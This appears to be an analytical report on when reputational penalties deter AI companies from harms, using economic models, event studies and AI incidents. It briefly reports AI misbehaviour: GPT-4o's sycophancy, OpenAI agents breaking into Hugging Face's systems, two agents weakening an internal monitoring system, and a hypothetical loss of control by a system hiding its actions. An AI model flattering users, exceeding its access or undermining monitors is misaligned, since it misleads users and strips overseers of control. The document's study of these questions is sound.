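# When Reputation Can Deter AI Harms: Visibility, Attribution and Timing

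## How reputation deters a company, and what it needs to work

Reputational deterrence is the pressure that customers, investors, staff and partners put on a company to avoid causing harm. After a scandal they may leave, or stay only on terms that are worse for the company. The reputational penalty is the future profit the company loses as a result, not counting fines and damages. Economists worked out much of the theory around 1980, for sellers who could cheat buyers on quality. The idea now comes up in arguments about frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

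A common worry is that reputation pushes AI companies to prevent embarrassing failures but does little to prevent catastrophic harm, meaning mass deaths or damage greater than the responsible company could pay for. This worry assumes that catastrophes fail the three conditions reputation needs to deter a company. Outsiders have to learn of the harm (visibility). They have to establish which AI system caused it and who answers for that system (attribution). And the loss of business has to follow the careless choice soon enough to matter to whoever made it (timing). It is not obvious that catastrophes fail these conditions, since some would be very hard to miss.

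### A harm that met every condition

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday the company knew it had a problem. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on 29 April that free users already had the old version back and paying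 users would get it later that day.

Outsiders could easily see this harm. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and shorter account. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) described widespread reports of the fault and rising concern among users, AI experts and former executives. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models, called it a big story and had already heard from several journalists who wanted to write about it. The chatbot carried OpenAI's name, so nobody had to trace the harm to the company. Bad press followed the release within days.

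The episode is more mixed as evidence that reputation deters. OpenAI repaired the fault quickly, but it had released the update despite a warning from some of its expert testers that the model felt slightly off. It went instead with the small sample of users who had tried the model and liked it. A new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, probably contributed to the fault. So customers, whose displeasure is supposed to keep a company careful, had at first rewarded the flaw. OpenAI mentions no lost subscribers or revenue in either of its accounts, and one can only guess how far fear for its reputation hastened the withdrawal. Its later promise to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch looks most like deterrence.

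### Reputation as an asset

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, imagine a market where no court enforces contracts and buyers cannot check quality before they pay. A firm can sell a cheaply made product at the high-quality price, but only once, because by the next period every buyer knows and nobody trusts the firm again. The firm therefore stays honest only if the discounted profits it expects from future sales exceed the one-time gain from cheating.

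In a perfectly competitive market, price equals cost and future profit is zero, so a firm has nothing to lose and always cheats, even when buyers share information perfectly. A firm will deliver the quality it promises only if the price is above cost. A frontier developer that still spends more than it earns would be risking the profit its investors expect later.

Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, treats the same price premium as the return on an investment. The algebra is easiest to follow in the earlier working paper, Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, where the price that keeps a seller honest is

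p = c + r(c − c₀)

Here c is the cost of a careful product, c₀ the cost of the worst product that buyers will accept, and r the interest rate per period. For example, if careful production costs $100, careless production costs $60, and interest is 5%, the price is $102. An honest seller earns $2 every period, starting now, which is worth $42 today. A seller who cheats also gains $42, by charging $102 for a product that cost $60 to make, but earns nothing afterwards. Honesty and cheating are therefore equally profitable at $102, and cheating is more profitable at any lower price. The $2 profit also repays a seller for building its reputation. A newcomer has to sell its first careful product at the careless price of $60, so it loses $40, and the $2 it earns in each later period is worth exactly $40 at the time of that first sale.

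In this model, poor visibility and delay both raise the premium needed to keep a seller honest. If buyers need five periods to discover the true quality, a seller can cheat for all five, and the premium needed rises from $2 to about $11. If buyers have only a one-in-ten chance of noticing in any period, it rises to $20. A seller whose margin stays at $2 will cheat in either case. Shapiro gives safety features as his example of a quality that buyers struggle to detect even after buying the product. He had concluded in an earlier article, *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* (1982), that reputation works only imperfectly because it rewards good quality with a lag.

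Klein and Leffler also assume attribution, meaning that buyers know which firm made each product. When buyers do not know, a firm that lowers its quality reduces future sales for the whole industry and bears only part of the loss. It damages the industry's collective reputation, which all members share and any one of them can harm.

In all of these models the victim is a customer, who can punish the seller by not coming back. People who never bought the product can't do this, so the company loses business over harm to them (third-party harm) only if its customers, investors or staff care about it. How much they care is an empirical question.

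Reputation deters differently from fines, liability and regulation. Courts set damages with the victim's loss in view, and regulators can forbid a careless practice before it hurts anyone. A reputational penalty instead results from many people's decisions about whom to deal with next, so it can be much larger or much smaller than the harm. It also needs no proof to a legal standard, which makes it quick and sometimes unfair. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compares liability with regulation by asking who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay in full, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what administration costs. The concerns about payment and escape apply to reputation in nearly the same way, because a company cannot lose more future profit than it would have earned, and it loses none if nobody connects it to the harm.

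### The condition for deterrence

These pieces fit into one inequality. Suppose that a precaution costs a company g dollars a year. Reputation alone makes the precaution worth buying if

Δp × v × a × δ^T × L ≥ g

- Δp is the added probability of the harm, per year, if the company skips the precaution.
- v is the chance that outsiders see the harm.
- a is the chance that they trace it to the company, once they have seen it.
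- δ is the yearly discount factor, the value today of a dollar due in a year.
- T is the delay, in years, between the careless choice and the loss of reputation.
- L is the profit that the company loses when that moment comes.

Because the terms multiply, a value near zero for any one of them nearly removes the incentive, however large the others are.

The inequality relies on simplifying assumptions. It treats the factors as independent, although a company that can hide a harm can often also hide the evidence that it was responsible. It allows for one loss, of one size, on one date, whereas real scandals come in waves and outsiders may punish recklessness more harshly than bad luck. It also assumes that the company estimates every term correctly. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, give a reason to doubt that last assumption for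 AI: neural networks are hard to interpret, their failures are hard to predict, and an overconfident developer will spend too little on safety. A company that estimates Δp at a tenth of its true value will perceive only a tenth of the incentive.

The inequality also counts only profit. Askell and colleagues reason the same way but call it a kind of worst case, since real companies consist of people who mostly do not want to hurt anyone. Fines and damages would add to the reputational loss.

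Two cases show how the terms interact. All the numbers are invented.

| | Chatbot scandal | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Added yearly probability (Δp) | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Chance that outsiders see it (v) | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| Chance that they trace it (a) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Yearly discount factor (δ) | no effect, as T is 0 | 0.8 |
| Delay (T) | 0 | 5 years |
| Profit lost (L) | $200 million | $1 trillion |
| **Incentive: the most worth spending per year** | **$95 million** | **about $147 million** |
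| Damage to society if it happens | $20 million | $10 trillion |
| **Expected social harm per year** | **$10 million** | **$10 billion** |

On these numbers, the company has a larger incentive to avert the catastrophe than the scandal. It would pay $120 million a year to avert the catastrophe, but not to avert the scandal. The inequality therefore does not support the crude version of the worry, that reputation leaves the worst harms wholly undeterred.

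For the scandal, the company's incentive to prevent harm is nine and a half times the expected harm to society, so it has reason to spend more on prevention than the harm justifies. For the catastrophe, the incentive is about 1.5% of the expected harm. Any precaution against the catastrophe that costs between $147 million and $10 billion a year would therefore be worthwhile for society but not for the company.

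Shortfalls in the three conditions explain only part of the missing 98.5%. Imperfect visibility removes a tenth of the incentive, doubtful tracing removes half of what is left, and five years of delay remove about two thirds of the remainder. The discount factor of 0.8 is low, equivalent to an interest rate of 25%; at 0.95 the incentive would be about $348 million. If outsiders were certain to see the catastrophe and trace it, and reacted at once, the incentive would be much larger, but still only $1 billion. That is a tenth of the expected harm, because society loses $10 trillion while the company loses $1 trillion, and no company can lose more than it is worth.

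### Seeing the harm and seeing the risk

The v in the inequality is the chance that outsiders see a harm after it happens. They might also see the risk beforehand, for example by learning that the company skipped a test or withheld an alarming result. If customers and staff punish the carelessness itself, the company loses business whether or not the disaster happens, and the tiny Δp drops out of the calculation. For very rare harms, a modest chance of exposure in advance can therefore matter more than near-certain exposure afterwards. Suppose, again with invented figures, that outsiders have a 10% chance each year of discovering that a developer skips an important precaution, and that the discovery would cost it $5 billion in future profit. The incentive to take the precaution is then $500 million a year, more than three times the incentive from fear of the catastrophe alone.

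The GPT-4o update's fault became highly visible only after release. OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it did not disclose its testers' doubts until the post-mortem. This was tolerable for a fault of that size, because people noticed the flattery and the company withdrew the update. Askell and colleagues point out that such a "wait and see" strategy, in which consumers learn how safe a system is from its failures after release, is poor when a failure could be irreversible or catastrophic.

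Outsiders also find it harder to see a risk before it causes harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, notes that developers keep private much of what they know about safety problems found during development and their models' results in internal tests. Companies do sometimes act before a risk has led to a catastrophe, however. The report describes how several companies added safeguards to new models before release in 2025, because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Concern for their reputations may have been part of the reason, alongside concern about the weapons.

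### The argument that AI weakens these incentives

Doubts about market incentives for AI safety predate ChatGPT. In 2019, Askell and colleagues, all then at OpenAI, started from the ordinary view that market forces (including reputation), liability law and regulation lead companies to take care. They argued that all three appeared weaker for AI than for other industries. Buyers cannot judge how safe a complex model is, much as air passengers cannot inspect aviation software. Many of the harms fall on third parties, such as defendants whom a biased risk-assessment tool misjudges. Other harms are diffuse. If AI systems erode trust in what people read online, for example, it may be difficult to hold any one company responsible. Future generations cannot punish the companies that harm them. And if a company can lose no more in a disaster than it is able to pay, it will give too little weight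 to the most extreme risks.

They argue that competition makes this worse, because a developer that cuts testing gets ahead, which gives its rivals a reason to cut theirs. They ask why drug companies, which also gain from being early, do not race to the bottom in the same way. Their most plausible answer is that regulators, courts and markets already make those companies bear more of the cost of safety failures.

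The paper's analysis covers the more pessimistic scenarios, in which arriving first brings at least a moderate advantage, but it concedes that arriving first may bring none. Its remark that little regulation aimed at AI yet existed is now dated. By early 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that a few jurisdictions were turning some safety practices into legal requirements. The paper also notes in a footnote that a failure that harms a large part of the population will also harm the company and its customers, so the company has some reason to care about it, though perhaps not enough.

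Bengio and colleagues write that private actors have fewer incentives to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace to their source. They add that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, and that a firm that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious rivals. Liability may not make up for these weak incentives, partly because the developer of a model, the businesses that build on it and the people who use it share responsibility.

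This statement closely matches the three conditions and has the backing of a large expert review. But it applies only if a harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and its example is non-consensual intimate imagery, which gravely harms the victims but is far from a catastrophe in the sense used here. Whether a given catastrophe would meet that condition is a separate question, and the answer may vary from one catastrophe to another.

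### Four kinds of catastrophe

Four kinds of AI harm differ enough to need separate treatment. All correspond to risks that Bengio and colleagues survey, and the following are first guesses about how well reputation would deter each.

If someone used an AI model to help make and release a pathogen, the world would notice the outbreak but might never learn that an AI model had helped, or which one. This is more likely if the attacker used an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's servers. In the worked example of a catastrophe, lowering the chance of tracing from one half to one in twenty reduces the company's incentive from $147 million to about $15 million.

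**A large cyberattack by AI agents.** AI agents are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. An attack that shut down hospitals or a power grid would be visible within hours, and the agents might leave records on their developer's machines. If the attack is certain to be noticed, the chance of tracing it is 90% and the delay is six months, reputation gives the developer an incentive of about $800 million to prevent the same invented catastrophe. If reputation can deter any catastrophe tolerably well, this seems the most likely one.

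**Loss of control** occurs when an AI system acts against the wishes of its developer and operators, and they cannot stop it. This is the hardest case to classify. If the system hid what it was doing, its actions would be almost invisible during the period when a reaction could still help. A visible failure might be easy to attribute to one company, but a severe enough failure would leave no functioning market in which to punish it.

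**Slow cumulative social damage** does not come from a single event. People might gradually hand over judgement to AI systems, for instance, or children might fail to develop skills they would otherwise have had. Bengio and colleagues note that it is difficult to tell a temporary disruption from a lasting effect on human autonomy. Many companies would have contributed, and the evidence could take decades to become clear. Lengthening the delay in the worked case from five years to twenty, with nothing else changed, cuts the incentive to about $5 million. The chances of seeing and tracing such damage would surely be lower as well.

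## What companies lose when they harm customers and when they harm outsiders

A company can lose little business over a harm if the people it hurt were never its customers, even when everyone sees the harm, the company is plainly responsible and the news reports it the same day. Someone who falls ill from living beside a chemical plant, for example, may never have bought anything from it, whereas an airline that crashes a plane kills its own customers. In the inequality from the previous section, a harm to outsiders that is visible, clearly attributable and quickly reported has v and a close to one and T close to zero, but L, the profit that the company loses, may be small. Economists can estimate L for companies with traded shares.

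### Splitting a fall in the share price

The usual method is an event study. Researchers find the day the market learned of the misconduct and subtract the overall market's return that day from the return on the company's shares. The difference is the abnormal return, the part of the price change that general market movements do not explain. Multiplying it by the company's market value the day before gives the loss in dollars.

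Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, separate the causes of that loss by subtraction. They imagine a firm with $100 in assets that investors value at 1.5 times its assets, or $150. Its managers falsely report assets of $110, so investors value it at $165. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the fraud comes out on a day when the firm's shares fall 42% and the market falls 2%. The abnormal return is −40%, a loss of $66. Of this, $15 returns the price to what it would have been with honest accounts. If investors correctly foresaw that the firm would pay $6 in fines and settlements, another $6 is the expected legal cost. The remaining $45 is investors' estimate of the reputational penalty.

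Because the method counts whatever is left over as reputational loss, that figure includes every error in the other terms. If investors had feared $20 in fines and the firm paid only $6, the method would count the extra $14 as lost reputation. The remainder also includes the time managers spend on the investigation and the cost of new controls, which Karpoff and colleagues deliberately count as part of the reputational loss.

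### False accounts and pollution

Karpoff, Lee and Martin collected all 585 enforcement actions for false accounts that US federal authorities began between 1978 and 2002, and could separate the losses by cause for 384 of the firms. These firms lost an average of 38% of their market value over the days when news of the case came out, and $152.5 billion in total. Fines and shareholder lawsuits account for 8.8% of that total, and the correction of inflated prices accounts for 24.5%. The other 66.6%, about $101.5 billion, is the reputational penalty, which is over 7.5 times the legal penalty. For each dollar by which a firm had inflated its value, it lost that dollar, another 36 cents in expected legal penalties, and $2.71 from damage to its reputation.

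The true loss may have been larger, because the study counts only losses on the announcement days, although the average case lasted more than 50 months and a third of the firms filed for bankruptcy. The penalty was heavier for firms that rely more on promises not spelled out in contracts, as one would expect if the loss came from damaged trust. But the sample contains only firms that the authorities caught, so a firm deciding whether to cheat would discount these figures by its chance of not being caught.

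False accounts harm investors, whom a firm will probably need again, while pollution mostly hurts people the polluter doesn't need. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies that broke environmental law lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties. They concluded that the law disciplines polluters much more than reputation does.

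Mirova, an asset manager, summarizes the study in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*. The study covers 478 violations between 1980 and 2000 and measures abnormal returns over two days around the first press report. Share values fell by an average of 1.69% when the report concerned an allegation and 1.58% when it concerned formal charges. The study also had data on fines for 148 of the events. The average fine or damage award was $13.2 million, and compliance and clean-up cost an average of $93.6 million. In the study's comparison, legal penalties averaged 2.26% of the violator's market value and the loss in share value only 0.62%, leaving no loss to attribute to reputation. Excluding cases that the press first reported at settlement, about 20.5% of the loss was possibly reputational, but this share was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

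Polluters may still lose some reputation. With so few documented fines, studies could easily miss a modest reputational loss, and share prices have sometimes fallen when pollution figures first became public. But the losses rose with the size of the eventual fine or damage award and showed no relation to the clean-up cost or the type of harm. If clean-up cost is a rough guide to the damage, investors were reacting to the fine and hardly at all to the damage.

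The sample ends before social media and before ethical investing became common, either of which could have changed the result. In *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019) repeated the original analysis, confirmed its result, and then ran it on more recent violations. Share prices fell by less than before, and the reputational penalty was again insignificant on average. Wehrly worked on both studies, so the replication is not fully independent.

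### The same regulators, different victims

Fraud and pollution differ in more than who gets hurt. False accounts show that a firm's managers lie, which matters to anyone about to sign a contract with them, whereas a leak may show only that a pipe was old. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) comes closer to isolating the role of the victim. It exam​ines firms penalised by the UK's financial regulators. The public hears about each case only once, in an announcement that also gives the full legal penalty, so researchers don't have to add up a string of partial revelations, as in the American data, or guess what fine investors expected.

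Across all the penalised firms, Armour and colleagues found reputational losses averaging nearly nine times the fines. These losses followed misconduct that harmed customers or investors, but not misconduct that harmed third parties. In an earlier version of the paper, Armour, Mayer and Polo (2011) reported that announcing a fine for harming third parties had, if anything, a weakly positive effect on the share price, which may be chance but is clearly not a penalty.

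In the worked example of a catastrophe, the company loses an assumed $1 trillion, nearly everything it could lose. If the victims were outsiders and most customers stayed, its loss, L, might be a tenth of that, and the incentive to prevent the catastrophe would fall from about $147 million a year to about $15 million.

A catastrophe, though, would harm far more people than an illegal discharge. A pandemic would also harm the developer's subscribers, shareholders and engineers, and Askell and colleagues made the same point about any failure that harms a large part of the population. Whether the victims are customers or outsiders should therefore matter most for harms that are large but contained, such as a cyberattack on hospitals in a country where the developer sells little.

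### Data breaches, and how firms repair the damage

Even when customers and staff are the victims, the penalty can be modest. In *Hacking corporate reputations*, Akey, Lewellen and colleagues (2026) studied data breaches because a breach usually reveals little about the quality of a firm's products. For instance, Coca-Cola's 2014 breach of employee records was unlikely to tell customers anything about its drinks. For comparison, the researchers studied 2,700 events from RepRisk, a data provider that tracks damaging news about companies.

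Share prices fell by 1% to 1.5% around both kinds of event. Surveys showed weaker brands after data breaches, and more customers left after the RepRisk events. In the working-paper version, Akey, Lewellen and colleagues (2024) also report that the firms' market value relative to book value stayed lower for up to five years. The fall in share prices may include fines and repair costs that investors expected, as well as any damage to reputation. It is close to the total fall in the pollution study, but far smaller than the 38% that firms lost over false accounts.

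After a breach, the firms were 12 percentage points more likely to discuss IT security in their annual reports, and the researchers conclude that they invested more in it. They also gave roughly $0.7 million to $1.5 million more a year to charity for four years, and their political action committees gave $100,000 to $250,000 more in the following election cycle. Their advertising did not increase. Firms that sell mainly to consumers increased their spending on good causes more than others did, and firms with large government contracts increased their political donations more.

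So firms try to repair their reputation with whoever matters most to their business. A charitable donation may improve a firm's standing as much as better security does, but only better security makes the next breach less likely. This weakens deterrence in a way the inequality leaves out, because a company that expects to win back its reputation cheaply after a harm has less reason to prevent it. A frontier developer could presumably repair its image in the same way.

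### What AI failures have cost so far

There is much less direct evidence on AI, and it is recent. *Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) is an event study of 120 AI service failures at listed companies. The failures reduced firm value, with larger falls at small firms and in more recent years. Inaccurate services caused the largest losses, followed in order by unsafe services, privacy breaches and unfair treatment.

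That ranking fits the pattern from other industries fairly well. Customers notice at once when a service gets things wrong, whereas a biased system may mistreat people who buy nothing from the company, such as job applicants or defendants. But the study sorts failures by type rather than by victim. Many unfair systems mistreat customers, and an unsafe product can hurt either group, so the ranking is only weak evidence for the pattern.

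*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) reports a much larger average abnormal loss of 21.04% after AI incidents, but this figure is based on five firms. A loss of that size would be nearly as large as the loss after accounting fraud is exposed. For the financial industry as a whole, the paper reports a loss of 0.13% over three days.

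The 21% average loss is best treated as a description of five cases. An average over so few firms can depend almost entirely on one or two of them. If two had lost half their value and the other three less than 2% each, the average would still be about 21%. If the losses had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, a hypothetical but plausible figure, the 95% confidence interval would run from a loss of about 58% to a gain of about 16%. Durongkadej and colleagues also find that the affected firms had a higher risk of bankruptcy and weaker cash flows than firms without incidents. The incidents may have caused this, but firms already in trouble might also have had more incidents, or lost value for other reasons at the same time.

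*The Social Risks of Generative AI* (Ceccarelli and Wang, 2026) studies the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 rather than a harm. The release made both the promise and the dangers of generative AI vivid to investors. The paper compares firms by their ESG ratings, the scores that agencies give companies for environmental, social and governance practices. In the two weeks after the release, low-rated firms did 4 percentage points worse than high-rated ones, after allowing for how much each firm stood to gain from AI. The gap was larger among firms more exposed to AI, and it came mainly from the social part of the rating, especially the handling of private data.

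Analysts did not revise their profit forecasts for low-rated firms any differently than for other firms, but option prices showed that investors were paying relatively more for protection against a collapse in the low-rated firms' shares. Ceccarelli and Wang infer that investors wanted a higher return for bearing a small chance of a large loss. One date is weak evidence for this, since other news also moves shares in any fortnight, but they found a similar pattern when OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in November 2023.

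This is fairly good news for reputational deterrence, because investors reacted to a risk before it had caused any loss. But the risks were breaches, lawsuits and fines, which cost the firm itself money. Investors have no comparable reason to value a firm less for a risk that would fall entirely on other people.

None of these studies measures what a frontier developer loses. Ceccarelli and Wang exclude technology firms so that they can study companies that use AI rather than those that build it. An event study also needs a daily share price, which a privately held developer such as OpenAI does not have. Its valuation changes only when it raises money or staff sell shares, and many other things will have happened in between. For a listed developer such as Alphabet, Google's parent company, one AI failure affects only a small part of a very large business. Researchers can look at revenue instead,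 such as OpenAI's after the agent break-ins of July 2026, but revenue also changes for many reasons.

### Whether buyers, insurers and auditors can pass the loss on

Outsiders may not need to punish a developer if someone with commercial power over it does. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue that insurance, auditing, procurement standards and investors' due diligence can turn AI risk into business risk. An insurer can charge a careless company more, an auditor can expose weak practices, a large buyer can refuse to sign without safety tests, and an investor can withhold money. Tomei, Jain and Franklin do not claim that market forces alone can protect society.

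They express the value of an AI investment as

RAV = E(X) − λσ(X)

where RAV is the risk-adjusted value, E(X) the expected return, σ(X) how widely the possible returns vary, and λ how much the investor dislikes uncertainty. As Tomei and colleagues point out, E(X) is a private return, and it leaves out harm to others unless someone explicitly puts it in. So the argument depends on whether the four mechanisms really do put it in.

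Two of the examples do not show whether companies would also act to protect outsiders. Owners of commercial property fitted new roofs when insurers raised their premiums, but the roofs protected the owners' own buildings. Zoom, the video-call company, brought in outside security firms and improved its encryption after criticism of its security, but the people at risk were its users.

Their example of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill is more relevant, because many of the victims had no dealings with BP. BP's market value fell by $105 billion, or 55%, far more than the average fall in the pollution study. BP paid $65 billion for the clean-up and legal settlements. The $40 billion difference doesn't reliably measure lost reputation, because the fall took weeks and investors may have feared an even larger bill. But the legal and clean-up costs were clearly a large part of what shareholders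 lost, and they gave investors part of their reason to press BP for change.

Liability insurance also depends on the law. An insurer pays what its client owes, so if the client would owe nothing to an injured outsider, the insurer has no reason to charge for that risk. If the client would owe something, a premium can make it pay for the risk years before any lawsuit. But insurers would struggle to set the right premium for AI. Tomei and colleagues note that the systems are opaque, liability law is unsettled, and many businesses depend on the same few models, so one fault could produce claims across whole industries at once.

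Buyers have more freedom, because they can write protection for outsiders into a contract whether or not the law requires it. The most detailed test of how much buyers' concerns affect a developer is theoretical. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a provider that sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency loses reputation or pays a fine, while the provider is assumed to suffer neither loss.

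The provider first decides how much safety training to do. It then bargains over the fee with each firm separately. Each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own purposes, and finally the firms compete for customers. A firm's cost per unit of output, before the fee, is

c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here n is how much safety training the provider does, and k is how much the firm does. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, reflects the imperfect fit between the provider's general training and each firm's task, and β sets how quickly training reduces accidents. The term b is the firm's loss from accidents that more training would prevent, and a is the loss that would remain even with a perfectly trained model.

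A safer model saves each firm money, so the provider can charge more for it. The firms' concern for their reputations therefore gives a provider with no reputation at stake a reason to make its model safer, which supports the argument of Tomei and colleagues. Competition also tends to make the firms do more safety training than would maximise the industry's total profit. But the provider pays for its own training before bargaining starts and keeps only part of the benefit. With subscription fees, for example, Tsoy's formulas imply that a provider that keeps half the benefit, with ρ at one half, does only a quarter of the training that would be best for the industry. The firms would gain by jointly paying it to do more, but each bargains alone.

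As long as the firms still do some safety training themselves, they make up for this shortfall, and the only effect is unnecessary expense. If they leave safety entirely to the provider, the product may be less safe. Making the provider bear part of the firms' existing liability doesn't help, because the provider recovers the money through higher fees. Adding new liability does increase safety training if training can prevent most of the accidents it covers. If training can't, the extra cost mainly makes the whole business less profitable, and training may even fall.

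Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks, and the model contains no injured outsiders, but its formulas suggest what would happen to them. The term b includes only losses that the firm bears. If an accident hurts nobody who can punish the firm, and no regulator fines it, b is zero, and neither the firms nor the provider does any safety training beyond the model's starting level. The result is less severe when the firm bears part of the harm. With β equal to 1, a firm that does its own training and bears one hundredth of the harm aims for a tenth of the training it would choose if it bore all the harm, and has ten times as many accidents. Buyers can therefore pass their own losses on to a developer, though not in full, but outsiders' losses have to reach the buyers first.

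### Who else might punish on outsiders' behalf

Employees could plausibly punish a company for harming outsiders. Frontier developers depend on researchers whom rivals would hire, so resignations could hurt them more than they would hurt most companies. However, the evidence from data breaches is not encouraging. Akey and colleagues found that firms raised pay by $600 to $1,200 a year per employee after breaches of employees' records, but not after breaches of customers' records. It seems firms had to placate staff when staff were the victims. Pay is a crude measure, though, because an employee who objects to how a company treats others may want a change of policy rather than a raise.

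Tomei and colleagues count 1,395 investors, managing $59 trillion between them, who have promised to consider more than profit by endorsing the United Nations' principles for responsible investment. Endorsing them is easy, though, and when one fund sells a polluter's shares, another can buy them. The RepRisk events are better evidence that bad conduct can lose a company business even when its victims are not customers. But the sample mixes social, regulatory and product scandals, so the overall result doesn't show how much of the business was lost because customers objected to the harm done to outsiders.

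Governments have great leverage over developers as customers. Tomei and colleagues put the US military's annual budget at $916 billion, and its suppliers have to meet its safety and security rules. Governments can also punish a developer on behalf of voters, who may never have bought anything from it. But a government may want the capabilities that make a system dangerous, and the contractors in the data-breach study responded to lost standing partly with political donations.

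Governments, as regulators and prosecutors, can fine a company directly for harming outsiders. These fines, which are separate from reputational penalties, accounted for most of the companies' losses in the pollution studies. In a column for VoxEU, Armour, Mayer and Polo conclude that penalties should be much greater for wrongs against third parties than for wrongs against customers or investors, which the market already punishes. But Brady and colleagues found that the average environmental penalty, though higher in the more recent period, had shrunk as a share of the violators' market value.

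## Harms and risks that outsiders cannot see

Customers, staff and regulators can punish a company only for what they know about. An AI developer does much of its careful or careless work on its own machines, where outsiders cannot see it, before anyone gets hurt. Some harms also stay hidden after they happen, because each victim loses too little to notice or never learns that an AI system was involved.

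### What stays inside the company

Frontier developers use new models internally for coding and research before releasing them, and they never release some of them. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, call this internal deployment and write that its governance appears absent. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) explains that internal deployment also avoids reputational pressure, because it produces no complaints from outside, whereas complaints about a public product often lead the company to improve it. Drug companies, by contrast, have to send the US regulator detailed plans and results before and during their trials.

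A model that the public has never heard of can harm outsiders. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI attributes much of the activity to a research model that it used only internally. Other internal failures may affect no one outside the company. Two of OpenAI's agents weakened an internal system for detecting misbehaviour, and the public learned of this only because the company announced it in October 2026, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

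Developers also decide which of their test results to publish. A company that tests thoroughly will find more alarming behaviour than one that tests little, so if both publish everything, the thorough company may look worse. That gives it a reason to test or publish less.

Outsiders cannot see weak security until someone exploits it, and a thief who copies a model has good reason to keep quiet. Companies' risk disclosures don't help outsiders much. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that US companies' cybersecurity warnings to investors were once associated with later breaches. The association weakened after the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, issued guidance in 2011 and companies began to include such warnings regardless of their actual exposure.

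A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, because of luck or late intervention. It may be the best available evidence of how careful a company is, but it leaves no victim to complain, so outsiders usually depend on the company to report it.

### Harms that never enter the count

Even a harm that has happened can fail to reach the public. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters between a harm and an entry in a public database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it, and make a lasting record. The record then has to reach someone who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definition of an incident. If half the harms that reached each filter passed it, one in 64 would get through all six.

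A shocking answer from an English-language chatbot easily meets the conditions for reputation to deter harm, because it goes viral and the company apologises. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this case with a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes of a non-English-speaking country. Each applicant sees only a refusal, nobody can afford to sue, and the lender may replace the model before anyone identifies the pattern.

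With slow harms, there is also no single event to report. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) points out that two leading databases define an incident as a single event, so they are unlikely to contain harms that build up over time. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a review of 1,331 incidents involving children, lists growing dependence on a chatbot and subtle persuasion among the harms that the records probably undercount.

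Mengesha and colleagues estimated the size of one such gap. They asked how often chatbots in the United States encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, when users sought support. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and had published figures on how well its models responded. The researchers applied these figures to all US chatbot users and estimated about 2.4 million conversations with such failures in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from news reports, had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Some of the later entries describe many cases at once, but their combined total is still at most about 110,000.

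The number of entries rose sixfold, while the estimated number of bad conversations rose by about two thirds. Relevant conversations tripled, from 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went badly fell from about 60% to about 33%. Judging by the incident count alone would have suggested that chatbots were becoming more dangerous, when each conversation was probably becoming safer. The estimate is rough because it assumes that other chatbots and their users resemble ChatGPT and its users. In their own uncertainty model, Mengesha and colleagues give only 59% weight to the conclusion that use grew while the rate of harm fell.

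Companies and investors have the same difficulty. Alfi and Cone (2026), in *Mapping the unknown*, written for the consultancy Oxford Economics, state that nobody knows how many AI incidents happen or what they cost, because there is no consistent system for tracking them. They found that companies' official filings describe AI risks too generically to show much about how often things go wrong or how badly. They propose a common way of classifying incidents and their costs in US finance, but had not yet tested it with people in the industry.

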